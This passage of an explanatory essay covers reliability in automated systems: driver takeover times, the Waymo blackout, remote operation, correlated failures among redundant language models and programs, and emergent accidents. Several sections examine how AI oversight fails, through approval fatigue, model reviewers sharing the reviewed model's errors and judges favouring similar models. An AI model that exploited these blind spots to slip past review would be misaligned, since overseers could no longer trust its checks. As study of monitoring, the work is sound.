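Drivers take longer to take over when the situation is less urgent. The average was 2.25 seconds in urgent situations and 3.95 seconds in the least urgent ones, and the longest times came from a study that gave drivers a 60-second countdown. A slow response is therefore not always a bad one. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, 2025), a later review, also links longer warnings with slower but better takeovers.

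The slowest drivers matter more for safety than the average. Martens and Zhang (2020), in *Transition from automated to manual driving*, caution that the analysis used group averages, so some individuals could have taken much longer, and that it measured how soon people took over rather than how well. If takeover times averaged 3 seconds with a standard deviation of 1.5 seconds, and followed a log-normal distribution, which has a long tail of slow responses, about 2% of drivers would need more than 7 seconds and about 0.3% more than 10. Most of the studies also used simulators, where drivers faced no risk of injury if they responded slowly.

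Under United Nations Regulation No. 157, which covers cars that keep themselves in lane on motorways, a car that asks its driver to take over must normally wait at least 10 seconds before starting its own stopping manoeuvre, though it may start at once after a severe failure. Ten seconds is nearly four times the average takeover time and is consistent with one of the earlier reviews that Zhang and colleagues cite. Another described anything under 7 seconds as too short for a fully distracted driver. The rule is also sensible because it doesn't rely on the driver alone. The car has to stop itself if nobody responds.

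A car can give 10 seconds' notice only of a problem it detects 10 seconds ahead, such as the end of a motorway, which at 110 kilometres an hour means from about 300 metres away. If a perception network fails to detect a pedestrian 30 metres ahead of a car travelling at 50 kilometres an hour, the car reaches the pedestrian in about 2.2 seconds. To stop in time, the driver has to start braking within about 1.2 seconds, less than half the average takeover time. The car gives no warning, because it has not detected the error. A driver might still brake in time if they are watching the road, but almost certainly won't if they are reading.

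### The San Francisco blackout

A robotaxi has no driver to warn, so its operator employs remote staff. They usually provide remote assistance, which means they answer questions or give advice while the car drives itself.

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, nearly a third of the utility's customers in the city (Fortune, 2025). Traffic lights went out across the city. The robotaxi company Waymo had more than 800 cars in the Bay Area (Jacobs, *Waymo's robotaxis froze when San Francisco's traffic lights went dark*).

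Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where every driver stops and then takes a turn. During a blackout, they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals in one day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). But the cars sometimes send a request for a remote worker to confirm that they may go, and the blackout caused a spike in these requests. The backlog delayed replies, and the waiting cars added to the congestion. Some stopped at junctions with hazard lights flashing, and others stopped in the middle, where drivers had to swerve around them.

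The cars also got in each other's way. A commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society notes that clearing such a jam may require freeing particular cars first, which is difficult if the remote staff deal with each car separately. As the outage continued and city officials urged people to stay off the streets, Waymo suspended the service, told its cars to pull over and park, and brought them back to their depots in waves. Service resumed the next day.

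Waymo attributes the gridlock mainly to the size of the outage and the number of dark signals. It doesn't state how many requests the cars made or how long they waited, so it's hard to judge how much the delays contributed. The 7,000 crossings show that the cars could usually cope with a dark signal. Waymo had introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution when its service was new, and they had worked in smaller outages.

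### Why the queue grew

An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose a fleet of 800 cars makes 100 requests an hour on a normal day, and each request takes a remote worker an average of one minute. On average, fewer than two workers are busy at a time. With five on duty, a car has only a 3% chance of having to wait, according to a standard queueing formula, so the operator seems to have plenty of staff.

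The formula assumes that the requests are independent, so that one car's question does not make another's more likely. In a blackout, one cause affects every car in the area. If 200 cars ask for help within ten minutes, the queue grows according to

backlog after *t* minutes = (*a* − *c*/*s*) × *t*

*a* is the number of requests per minute, *c* is the number of workers and *s* is how many minutes each request takes. With 20 requests a minute and five workers who each take one minute per request, the backlog after ten minutes is (20 − 5) × 10 = 150 cars. The last car in the queue waits another 30 minutes.

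The jam can then make each request harder to resolve. If the average time rises to two minutes, the five workers need 80 minutes instead of 40 to answer all 200 requests. The stationary cars may also block others, which then need help. At one minute per request, keeping up from the start would take 20 workers, and on a normal day at least 18 of them would usually have nothing to do.

An operator can keep extra staff on call or withdraw cars from the affected area early. Waymo chose to reduce the need for help by sending its cars information about power cuts so that they can cross dark junctions "more decisively". That should shorten the queue, but fewer confirmations also give people fewer chances to notice an error. Whether the change makes the cars less safe depends on how often the remote staff had been overruling them, a figure Waymo's account does not include.

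Missy Cummings, an engineer and former adviser to the US road safety regulator, told Reuters that the federal government should require backup remote operations for catastrophic failures. She and Koopman want robotaxi companies to meet extra permit conditions once their fleets reach a certain size. Koopman also argues that regulators should now demand proof that the cars could cope with an earthquake.

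### When the connection fails

An earthquake could cut off the remote staff altogether, as a lost connection may have done in Wuhan. Brettin and colleagues analyse a harder case, in which the car loses its connection where it can't drive itself.

In one example, an automated car reaches a construction site that is outside its operational design domain. It calls a remote operator, who guides or drives it through. If the connection fails halfway, the operator can no longer control the car. The car could fall back on its own driving system, but that system was not designed for construction sites, which is why the car called for help. The car might hit a worker, or brake so hard that the driver behind runs into it.

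Fitting a car with radios for several networks doesn't solve this, because the manufacturer doesn't control the mobile phone masts or how many other people are using them. Braking in a straight line isn't reliable either. In an earlier study, some of the same researchers simulated a remotely driven car that lost its connection and braked on a city road with another car behind. They tried various braking strengths and reaction times, and judged the manoeuvre unsafe under their assumptions.

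Brettin and colleagues therefore propose that a person should drive or guide a car remotely only where the car can reach an adequate minimal risk condition without a connection. A separate on-board system would have the sole task of bringing the car to that condition. At the construction site, it would have to recognise workers and barriers well enough to stop among them, but wouldn't have to find the way out. A lost connection would then interrupt the journey without leaving the car in an undefined state.

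The drawback is that remote operators could no longer take over everywhere the automation fails, and being able to do so is a large part of their appeal. The proposal is also only a concept so far. Brettin and colleagues do not specify a design for the stopping system, which may need learned perception that works where the main system does not. Other researchers have suggested a simpler rule, that the operator should always keep enough clear road ahead for the car to brake if the connection drops. This protects people in front of the car but not a driver following too closely.

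### Approving an agent's actions

Someone who approves an agent's actions in advance has an advantage over a pilot or driver, because the agent can usually wait. The harness can hold a payment or deletion until the person answers, so no harm occurs in the meantime. This works only if the harness enforces the wait and the agent has no other way to carry out the action.

The person's attention can still run out. Suppose an agent asks for approval 200 times a day and one of the requests is harmful. Checking each for a minute would take more than three hours. Checking each for five seconds would take about 17 minutes, but five seconds is barely enough to read a command, let alone work out its effects. A person who finds nothing wrong in hundreds of requests may also stop looking closely, as can happen with a monitor whose alarms are mostly false. Asking only about actions that are hard to undo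 would leave more time for each request.

The person also needs information that the agent may not have. Kaynar and colleagues' agent took a total from half a revenue table. A manager asked to approve an email with that total would see a plausible figure and no sign of missing data, unless ordinary software added the row counts to the approval request.

The share of requests that people approve is a poor measure of how well they check. Someone who approves 99% may be supervising a very good agent or may have stopped reading. A developer can test how well people check by planting known errors among the usual number of ordinary requests, without saying which requests are planted, and counting how many of the errors people reject.

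## Do redundant AI components fail independently?

A monitor, a backup controller or a person who approves an agent's payments gives the system a second chance to avoid harm. How much this helps depends on whether the safeguard fails on the same occasions as the component it backs up. Engineers call it a common-mode failure when several supposedly separate components fail in the same way on the same occasion. *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS* (Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of the North American blackout of 2003, when backup systems failed in the same way as the primary systems they resembled.

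### What a few shared failures cost

Suppose a car has two obstacle detectors and brakes if either reports an obstacle. Each detector misses one obstacle in 1,000. If the misses are independent, the chance that both miss a given obstacle is 0.001 × 0.001, or one in a million.

Engineers often allow for shared causes with the beta-factor model, which assumes that a fixed share *β* of each detector's failures affects both at once. If each detector fails with probability *p*,

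*P*(both fail) = *β* × *p* + ((1 − *β*) × *p*)²

With *β* at 5%, the first term is 50 in a million and the second is about 0.9 in a million, so the detectors fail together about 51 times in a million.

| Share of failures that affect both | Joint failures per million obstacles | Improvement over one detector |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 1,000 times |
| 0.1% | 2 | 500 times |
| 1% | 11 | 91 times |
| 5% | 51 | 20 times |
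| 10% | 101 | 10 times |

With *β* at 5%, a third detector of the same kind would cut joint failures only from 51 to 50 in a million, because the shared failures would affect it too.

For pumps and valves, engineers can estimate *β* from records of past failures. Two newly trained neural networks have no such record, and the beta-factor model doesn't explain why they would fail together.

### Inputs that are hard for everyone

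Two teams that have no contact can still write programs that fail on the same inputs, because some inputs are harder than others for almost anyone. Eckhardt and Lee proposed this explanation in a 1985 theoretical model, which *The Multiple Facets of Software Diversity* (Baudry and Monperrus, 2014) reviews.

Let *θ*(*x*) be the chance that a randomly chosen program fails on input *x*. For two programs developed separately, the chance that both fail on that input is *θ*(*x*)². Averaged over all inputs, this gives

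*P*(both fail) = (average of *θ*)² + variance of *θ*

If the components failed independently, only the first term would remain. The variance measures how much inputs differ in difficulty, and it is zero only if all inputs are equally hard.

Suppose a pedestrian detector has a 0.1% chance of failing on 99% of images and a 50% chance on the other 1%, which show people half hidden at dusk. Its average failure rate is

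0.99 × 0.001 + 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.00599

If two such detectors failed independently, they would fail together on about 0.0036% of images (0.00599²). The actual figure is

0.99 × 0.001² + 0.01 × 0.5² ≈ 0.0025

or 0.25%, which is about 70 times as high. Almost all the joint failures come from the dusk images.

Littlewood and Miller extended the model in 1989 to programs developed by different methods, which may find different inputs hard. Suppose a camera network struggles with the dusk images, while a laser scanner struggles with a different 1%, such as scenes in heavy spray. The chance that both fail is then

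0.98 × 0.001² + 0.02 × 0.5 × 0.001 ≈ 0.000011

This is less than a third of what independence predicts. A designer who wants redundancy should therefore look for components with different weaknesses. Having separate teams build the components may not be enough to achieve this.

### Programs written by people and by agents

In N-version programming, several teams write a program to the same specification. All the versions run on each input, and the system uses the majority answer. In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested whether such versions fail independently. They had 27 students from two universities each write a program that decides from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. Each program had to pass 200 tests before running on a million random inputs. The programs rarely failed, but they failed together significantly more often than they would have if their failures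 were independent.

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI in place of the students. They combined five agent systems with 23 language models and asked for the program in Python, Rust and Pascal. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200 tests, and 27 of those then got all one million inputs right. There were 429 inputs on which at least two programs failed, compared with about 115 expected if the programs failed independently.

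Most of these failures came from one mistake in geometry. Under the specification, each program had to check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points, which can be much larger than the smallest circle that contains them. For the points (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1), the smallest circle has a radius of 5, but the circle through all three has a radius of 13. If the permitted radius is 6, a program with this bug wrongly reports that the points don't fit.

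The bug appeared in all three languages and in programs from several agent systems. Within each language, programs failed together on 419 inputs. If they had failed independently, the expected number would have been 24 for Python, 5 for Rust and 3 for Pascal. Testing was also unlikely to reveal the bug, because one that affects 419 inputs in a million has a 92% chance of going undetected in 200 random tests.

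Ron and colleagues then took a majority vote in every possible group of three programs. The average number of failures fell from 387.44 for a single program to 130.99 for a group. They consider this strong evidence that N-version programming with agents is useful. But one program, with 10,469 failures, accounts for over half of the failures across all the individual programs, and part of the improvement comes from the other two programs in a group outvoting it.

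The published averages are consistent with 18 of the 48 programs failing on the same 419 inputs. If at least two of the three programs in a group come from those 18, the vote is wrong on all 419. This happens in 31% of groups, so the average group would fail on about 131 inputs, which matches the reported average. Voting therefore removed nearly all the failures unique to one program, but none of the shared failures in groups where at least two programs shared the bug.

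The experiment used only one specification, but Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, covered 224 programming problems, 12 models and five languages. They measured how much of the promised benefit voting delivers:

effectiveness = (reliability with voting − average reliability of the members) / (reliability if failures were independent − average reliability of the members)

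An effectiveness of 1 means that voting helps as much as it would if the programs failed independently, and 0 means that it doesn't help. Effectiveness was 0.43 for groups of three programs and 0.44 for groups of five. Single programs solved 88% of the problems, groups of three solved 90%, and groups of five solved 91%.

Effectiveness depended mainly on the choice of models:

| What the three programs had in common | Effectiveness if all the same | Effectiveness if mixed |
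|---|---|---|
| Model | 0.27 | 0.44 |
| Programming language | 0.37 | 0.44 |
| Style of prompt | 0.41 | 0.44 |

Even the most reliable pair of models was 97% reliable, slightly worse than its stronger member alone, at 98%. A developer who can identify the best model in advance may therefore do better to use that model alone than to take a vote.

Failures were also more closely aligned on edge cases, such as the largest permitted input, than on ordinary tests, as Eckhardt and Lee's model would predict. This is a problem for safety because a backup matters most in unusual conditions.

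Programs that fail on different tests can still share a weakness. For a problem about connected values on a grid, 34 faulty programs failed in 16 different patterns. Most of the programs shared an underlying fault because they relied on overall quantities, such as the size of the grid, instead of its layout. A developer who compared only the test results would have overestimated how different the programs were.

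The study used problems from programming contests and did not include the largest models available in 2026. Nogueira and colleagues argue that contest problems favour independent failures because their specifications are precise, whereas real specifications contain ambiguities that several models may misread in the same way. This is plausible, but their study doesn't test it.

### Language models that make the same mistakes

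Language models also share mistakes outside programming. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of over 350 models. One of its datasets, from Stanford's Helm leaderboard, covers 71 models and about 14,000 multiple-choice questions with four options each. When two of these models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. If they had chosen at random among the three wrong options, they would have matched 33% of the time.

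More accurate models agreed more on their errors, even when they came from different companies. On Helm, a one-standard-deviation increase in a model's accuracy was associated with about 5.5 percentage points more agreement, while coming from the same company was associated with about 2.2 points more. Buying a second model from another company is therefore a weak safeguard by itself.

Faulty answer keys could explain part of the trend. If the official answer to a question is wrong, all the models that answer correctly appear to make the same mistake. Such questions make up a larger share of the apparent errors of more accurate models.

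Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend with a different measure. Two models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right on 81% of questions by chance, so their overall agreement reveals little. The measure corrects for this:

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The measure also accounts for the probability each model gives each answer. By this measure, models' mistakes became more similar as the models became more capable.

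Better models can make a redundant system safer even if they share more of their errors. Suppose each of two models is wrong on 10% of tasks and a fifth of its errors are shared. By the beta-factor formula, both are wrong on 2.6% of tasks. If the error rate falls to 2% but half of the errors are now shared, both are wrong on 1.0%. However, adding the second model now cuts the error rate by a factor of only 2, compared with 3.8 before.

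### When every model is wrong

Developers often decide whether to combine models by looking at how strongly the errors of each pair are correlated. For more than two models, these figures can't reveal how often all of them fail. Here are two possible sets of results for models A, B and C on four questions:

| Question | Wrong in the first set | Wrong in the second set |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A and B | A, B and C |
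| 2 | A and C | A |
| 3 | B and C | B |
| 4 | None | C |

In both sets, each model is wrong on two questions, and each pair of models is wrong together on one. But the three models are never all wrong on the same question in the first set, while in the second they are all wrong on a quarter of the questions.

Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models from 21 providers on 330 mathematics problems. Every model was wrong on 17 of the problems, or 5.2%. Estimates based on the correlations between pairs of models predicted only 2.1% to 2.3%. The estimate was accurate for two models and got worse as Chen added more.

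A small group of problems that every model gets wrong would produce this pattern. Suppose 2% of problems are of this kind, and each model independently has a 20% chance of error on the rest. Two models would both be wrong on 5.9% of problems, five would all be wrong on 2.03%, and fifty would still all be wrong on 2%.

This limits how well any method that selects one of the models' answers, such as voting, can score. In Chen's test the limit was 94.8%, while the best single model scored 83.6%. Getting close to the limit requires knowing which model to trust on each problem. In a separate test with 15 models, a program trained to choose the best model for each question achieved 9% of the possible gain, and three more sophisticated methods gained nothing or made results worse.

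The test format also affects the result. Chen posed the same 79 science questions with and without answer options. With options, at least one model was right every time. Without them, all the models were wrong on ten questions, or 12.7%. In a large group, some model will usually guess a multiple-choice answer correctly, but this doesn't protect anyone because the system can't tell which model guessed right. Multiple-choice tests can therefore make a group of models look safer than it is.

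The 5.2% figure is based on only 17 problems, and its statistical margin runs from 3.0% to 8.1%. It also includes problems on which the models gave different wrong answers. Different wrong answers are much less dangerous in a system that should fail safe, because the disagreement can trigger the fallback.

### One model checking another

If two models answer separately and the system acts only when they agree, an error gets through only when both make the same one. On the Helm questions, when both models were wrong, they gave the same answer 60% of the time, so this rule would have stopped the other 40% of those errors. It would also have stopped the system whenever only one model was wrong, blocking that model's error but also the other model's correct answer.

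More often, a developer asks a second model to review the first one's work. Suppose an agent makes 50 errors in 1,000 tasks and the reviewer misses 10% of errors. If the misses are independent, five errors get through. But if the agent made 20 of the errors because it misread the instructions, and the reviewer misreads them the same way, the reviewer passes all 20 plus three of the other 30, so 23 errors get through.

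A test with artificial mistakes might not reveal this. If the developer swaps digits or deletes sentences, the reviewer may find 90% of the changes, because neither model would have made those mistakes. A better test uses errors the agent has made.

Kim and colleagues used models as judges and found that each one overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from the same company. A judge that would give the same wrong answer marks it as correct. Goel and colleagues tested nine judges, and all of them gave higher scores to models similar to themselves, even after a correction for accuracy. For example, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B accepted 71% of the answers from a smaller Qwen model and 67% of those from a Llama model, although the Llama model was more accurate on a multiple-choice version of the test (51% to 41%).

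A developer could choose a better reviewer with a way to predict which models will fail together. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, tried this by compressing text. A compression program shortens text by finding repeated patterns, so if two models write in similar patterns, their combined text compresses well. The distance between texts *x* and *y* is

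distance = (*C*(*xy*) − the smaller of *C*(*x*) and *C*(*y*)) / the larger of *C*(*x*) and *C*(*y*)

where *C* is the compressed size and *xy* is the two texts joined together. If two texts compress to 100 and 120 bytes separately and 125 bytes together, the distance is 25/120, or 0.21. If they take 215 bytes together, it is 0.96.

Tieman and Markou applied this to 38 models' responses to 100 open-ended prompts, correcting for how often each model used particular characters. They compared the distances with errors on ten unrelated benchmarks. Models that were further apart gave the same wrong answer less often. On a scale where 0 means no more agreement than chance, shared errors fell from 0.167 among the most similar pairs to 0.086 among the most different. Comparing the meanings of the responses was, by itself, almost no help in predicting shared errors.

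The method needs no record of past failures, so a developer could use it before deployment. But the correlation was only −0.216 after corrections for accuracy and meaning, which corresponds to about 5% of the remaining variation between pairs. The method can therefore help narrow a list of candidates, but it can't establish that a particular reviewer is independent. It also compares only pairs, so it may miss problems that cause a whole group to fail.

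Reviewers do better with evidence from another source, such as the consistency check that Dip and colleagues used for counts.

### Layers that share an assumption

Safety engineers use the term "defence in depth" for several layers of protection, each meant to stop what the others miss. Even entirely different kinds of layers can fail together if they all depend on the same assumption. Leonard Dung and Florian Mai raised this concern in 2025 about combining AI safety techniques.

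The developer of the agent that added up half a revenue table might train it to admit failure, require a status line, have a second model review its report and ask a manager to approve the email. All four layers depend on the tool's result containing some sign of trouble. Here it contains none, so all four can miss the error.

Suppose each layer catches 90% of errors. If they were independent, all four would miss one error in 10,000. If 1% of errors violate the shared assumption and pass every layer, the share that gets through is

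0.01 + 0.99 × 0.1⁴ ≈ 0.0101

or about one in 100. A fifth layer with the same assumption would make almost no difference. A count of the rows in the full table would, because it doesn't rely on the tool's result.

The 1% is an invented figure. To find the real one, a developer would have to record which layers missed each known error, because each layer's average miss rate doesn't show how often the layers miss the same errors. Listing each layer's assumptions is also useful. For example, a checker that relies on the same perception network as the planner shares the planner's most important assumption.

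### How to get more diversity

Redundancy still helps when components share some failures. If two detectors share 5% of their failures, they fail together one-twentieth as often as a single detector fails. Bloomfield and colleagues conclude from experiments with conventional software that adding a second, differently designed program typically reduces the chance of failure by a factor of 10 to 100.

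That is a much larger benefit than recent experiments with AI found, partly because the systems combine their components differently. One of the experiments behind the conclusion counted a pair of programs as failing only if both failed, which is the right measure for a car that brakes when either detector reports an obstacle. But a group of language models has to produce one answer, and a majority can outvote the model that is right.

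Software products developed separately can have very different faults. Baudry and Monperrus describe a study of 181 bugs in four database programs, including Oracle and PostgreSQL. Only four of the bugs affected two of the programs, and none affected more than two. Language models are developed less separately, because their developers draw on overlapping collections of text.

Different sensors are probably the most reliable source of diversity for a vehicle, since darkness affects a camera but not a laser scanner. Bloomfield and colleagues also recommend different training data, network designs and development tools, and a testing team that is independent of the developers. Their test vehicle, a modified golf cart, measured distance with both a stereo camera and a laser scanner. When two such channels disagree, there is no majority, so the system has to stop, check a third channel or give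 more weight to one of the two.

Changing the prompt does little to make redundant language models fail independently, but changing the model helps more. The models should also be about equally good. When Chen combined three models of unequal quality on a hard test, a majority vote scored an average of 10 percentage points below the best model, because the weaker models outvoted it. With models of similar accuracy, combining three different models scored an average of 2.7 points higher than combining three answers from the best one.

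Comparing diverse versions can also help find bugs before deployment. In an early project that Baudry and Monperrus describe, three teams each wrote a controller for a protection system, and comparing the programs' outputs was an effective way to find remaining bugs. The same method would have exposed the circle bug, because 27 of the agents' programs handled those inputs correctly. A person who looks into a disagreement can correct the program or clarify the specification, which a vote can't do. Agents make diverse versions much cheaper to produce than when each one needed its own team.

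Retraining can undo diversity that a developer has achieved. Bloomfield and colleagues retrained a network that detects attacks in computer traffic. Its accuracy rose from 97.7% to 99%, but it misclassified 784 of the 170,603 test cases that it had previously got right. If a vehicle's camera network had been compensating for a weakness in the laser scanner, a similar change could create a common-mode failure even as the network's average score improved. Bloomfield and colleagues did not observe this in a vehicle, but they found no reason to rule it out. A developer therefore needs to measure again how often the channels fail together after each update.

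## Can a system fail when every part works as designed?

A system can fail even when no part has gone wrong, unlike in a common-mode failure, where several parts go wrong together. NASA lost its Mars Polar Lander in December 1999, probably because the software shut off the engines about 40 metres up. When the legs unfolded during the descent, they jolted the sensors that were meant to detect the ground, and the software treated the jolt as a landing. The software followed its requirements, which did not mention such jolts even though engineers knew that the sensors could respond to them.

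Emergent behaviour arises from the interaction of a system's parts and cannot be identified by examining any one of them. This matters for fail-safe components because a part can enter its own safe state and still help cause an accident elsewhere.

### Can such accidents be prevented?

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some systems will have accidents like this however well people run them. He started from the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and identified two properties that are dangerous together. In a system with complex interactions, parts affect one another in ways that nobody planned and operators can't see at the time. In a tightly coupled system, each step quickly leads to the next, with little room for delay or improvisation.

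A university has complex interactions but loose coupling, so a mistake in one department can usually wait a few days to be fixed. A dam is tightly coupled but fairly easy to understand. A nuclear plant has both complex interactions and tight coupling. Its operators need freedom to investigate surprises themselves, but events move so fast that they also need strict central procedures, and Perrow thought no organisation could fully provide both. He called accidents in such systems "normal" because they follow from the system's structure, though he did not think they were frequent.

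Extra safety equipment can make a system less safe, because each device adds interactions. Designers of the Fermi 1 reactor near Detroit added zirconium plates below the core as a late safety measure. In 1966 a plate came loose and blocked the flow of coolant, and some of the fuel melted.

Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, including Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin and Karlene Roberts, found organisations that seemed to contradict Perrow. Aircraft carriers, air traffic control and a Californian nuclear plant had operated for years with very few serious accidents. Their staff trained constantly, and in an emergency whoever knew most made the decisions, whatever their rank.

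A good safety record is weaker evidence than it seems, though. Thirty years without an accident are statistically compatible with a true rate of up to one every ten years. The political scientist Scott Sagan also found many near misses when he compared the two views using the history of US nuclear weapons in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). One night in October 1962, a guard at a base in Minnesota mistook a bear climbing the fence for an intruder, shot at it and raised the sabotage alarm. Faulty wiring set off the wrong alarm at an airfield in Wisconsin, and nuclear-armed fighters prepared to take off before an officer stopped them.

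Nancy Leveson, in *Engineering a Safer World* (2011), treats safety as a control problem. Every safe system depends on constraints, such as "the engines must not shut off before landing", and an accident happens when nothing enforces one of them. A controller, whether a person or a program, acts on its model of the process it controls. If that model is wrong, the controller can issue a dangerous command even if it has no fault itself. Her method therefore has analysts consider, for each command, what would happen if the controller failed to give it, gave it when it was unsafe, mistimed it, or applied it for too long or too short a time.

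Leveson and several colleagues argued in 2009 that Perrow and the Berkeley researchers both confuse safety with reliability. Leveson's group also considered aircraft carriers less tightly coupled than they look, since a pilot can usually abandon a landing and try again.

Perrow concluded that society should give up some systems, including nuclear power, because their accidents would be inevitable and catastrophic. Leveson thinks engineers can usually find the missing constraint and enforce it. They disagree mainly about whether anyone can find the constraint before the accident.

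### The Washington Metro collision

The 2009 Metro collision gives some support to both sides. The NTSB's *Collision of Two Washington Metropolitan Area Transit Authority Metrorail Trains* (2010) explains that the track circuits used a coded audio signal instead of a battery's steady current. A transmitter module in a control room sent the signal into the rails at one end of a block, and a receiver module picked it up from the other end. As in the older circuits, the relay stayed up only while the right signal arrived.

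Near Fort Totten station, one transmitter also produced unwanted pulses, called parasitic oscillation. The pulses reached the receiver through the metal racks that held the modules instead of through the rails. Because they matched the timing of the coded signal, the receiver accepted them as valid and held the relay up even when a train was on the track.

Five days before the collision, a crew had replaced the device that feeds the signal into the rails with another manufacturer's version. To get the relay to rise when the track was empty, the crew increased the transmitter's power from 30% to 55%, well within its design limits. In later tests, the pulses did not make the circuit miss trains at either 30% or 60%. At 55%, the circuit missed almost every train for five days. Those trains were unharmed because they rolled on into the next block, which detected them.

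On 22 June, train 214 entered the block at about 25 miles an hour, below its limit of 45, because of congestion ahead. When the circuit stopped detecting the train, the control system stopped sending it speed commands. A train without a command defaults to a speed of zero, so it stopped, entirely inside the faulty block. The following train had also stopped, but 39 seconds later it received a command to travel at 55 miles an hour. A curve and a fence hid the train ahead until it was too late to brake, and nine people died in the collision.

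A fail-safe train should stop when the signal disappears. Here, stopping left the train where the control system couldn't detect it.

The NTSB gives a failure of the track circuit modules as part of this accident's probable cause, but the relays and the devices between the rails met their specifications. The manufacturer had also considered an earlier, continuous form of the oscillation harmless. The danger came from the combination of the pulses, the racks, the power setting and a slow train.

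The control centre had software to detect faulty circuits, but it raised about 8,000 alarms a week. Most came from roughly 100 of the 3,000 circuits, and the software deleted these alarms after 60 seconds if nobody had acknowledged them. The NTSB concluded that controllers could not have been expected to notice the danger.

Perrow's account fits the path through the racks, which nobody had planned or could see. A 1980 analysis of how Metro trains might collide had not considered track circuit failures. Leveson's account fits the later history better. After two near-collisions in 2005, Metro developed a test that would have found the Fort Totten fault, but none of the technicians investigators interviewed knew about the test. By 2009 the constraint was known, but nobody enforced it. The constraint would have been much harder to identify in 1980, without those near-collisions to learn from.

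### Two days of trading pauses

Stock exchanges use a simple fail-safe that pauses trading when prices move too fast. It had very different effects on two days five years apart.

The CFTC and SEC's *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), a report by staff of the two US market regulators, describes a crash that began with an ordinary computer program. At 2:32 p.m., a fund company began using it to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts, which track an index of large US companies and were worth about $4.1 billion. The program targeted a selling rate of 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price.

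High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell extremely quickly, bought many of the contracts and then sold them on, often to each other. This raised the trading volume, so the fund company's program sold faster. In one 14-second period, the high-frequency traders traded over 27,000 contracts but ended up with only about 200 more than before.

A simplified calculation shows how this feedback works. If each contract that the program sells leads to *k* trades in the next minute, then

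next volume = other trading + *k* × 0.09 × current volume

Suppose a program sells contracts equal to 9% of the market's recent volume, and each contract it sells leads to *k* contracts of trading in the next minute. If other trading is 10,000 contracts a minute and *k* is 10, the volume rises from 10,000 to 19,000 and then 27,100, and the program's sales rise from 900 a minute to 1,710 and 2,439. If *k* is above about 11, the volume grows without limit. This can happen even when each program follows its own rules exactly, because *k* depends on how the programs respond to each other. A programmer can't find it by checking only one of them.

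The price fell by more than 5% in four and a half minutes, and buy orders shrank to less than 1% of their morning level. The exchange's software then paused trading in the contract for five seconds. During the pause, traders could still enter, change or cancel orders, according to CME Group (2010), which owns the exchange. Buyers returned, and the price soon began to recover even though the fund company's program kept selling until about 2:51.

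Other pauses made things worse that afternoon. Many firms that normally offer to buy and sell shares had programs that stopped trading when prices moved too far, so that staff could check for bad data and other risks. This was sensible for each firm, but with so many of them out of the market, some shares had almost no buyers. Over 20,000 trades took place at prices at least 60% above or below the 2:40 prices, including some at a penny and some at $100,000. The exchanges later cancelled them.

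US exchanges responded by introducing automatic five-minute pauses for any share or fund that can't trade within a band around its recent average price. The SEC's *Equity Market Volatility on August 24, 2015* (2015) reports that E-Minis had fallen to their 5% limit before the stock market opened that morning. InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide* reports that 1,278 trading halts followed, of which 1,058 affected 327 exchange-traded products, or about three halts for each.

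Most of these products are funds that hold a basket of shares and themselves trade like a share. Trading firms normally keep a fund's price close to the value of its basket by buying whichever is cheaper and selling the other. But other safeguards kept nearly half of the underlying shares from trading when the New York Stock Exchange opened, so it was hard to tell what the funds were worth. According to an article on Hedge Fund Alpha, many firms without this information stopped trading the funds against their baskets. The article adds that the pause rules were meant for trouble in a single share, not for hundreds of pauses at once.

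The safeguards probably prolonged the disruption but did not start it. A fund that tracks Nasdaq shares also swung sharply, although all those shares opened on time. Eighty percent of exchange-traded products had no halt. Gerig and Murphy, in *The Determinants of ETF Trading Pauses on August 24th, 2015*, attribute the halts to a jump in trading volume and a drop in offers to trade. ICI, the fund industry's trade association, blames the trading rules rather than the design of the funds, but it has an obvious interest in that conclusion.

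### When a local stop helps

The pause in 2010 stopped trading in one contract for everyone at the same moment, which gave traders time to place new orders. In 2015 the safeguards stopped trading in parts of a linked market at different times, which left traders in the other parts without prices they needed. When firms withdrew in 2010, the rest of the market also lost buyers it relied on.

A local fail-safe helps if the rest of the system can work without the part while it is stopped. The other parts also need to detect that it has stopped. At Fort Totten, the control system treated the block as empty and sent the next train forward.

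Suppose each stop triggers *R* further stops on average. One initial stop then leads to a total of

1 + *R* + *R*² + … = 1 / (1 − *R*)

as long as *R* is below 1. The total is 2 if *R* is 0.5 and 10 if *R* is 0.9. If *R* is above 1, the stops can spread through the whole system. Spare capacity lowers *R*, and so does recent data that other parts can use in the meantime. But *R* can rise under load, as it did in the Waymo blackout, when waiting cars blocked others.

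The length of the stop matters too. FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash* reports that members of a committee that advised the regulators thought the five-second pause had worked well but could be too short after major news. A longer pause gives people more time to understand what is happening, but others must do without the part for longer.

### Groups of AI agents

A group of AI agents can easily have both of Perrow's properties, interactive complexity and tight coupling. The agents exchange ordinary text, so nobody can list all the ways they might affect each other, and they can act on a message within seconds.

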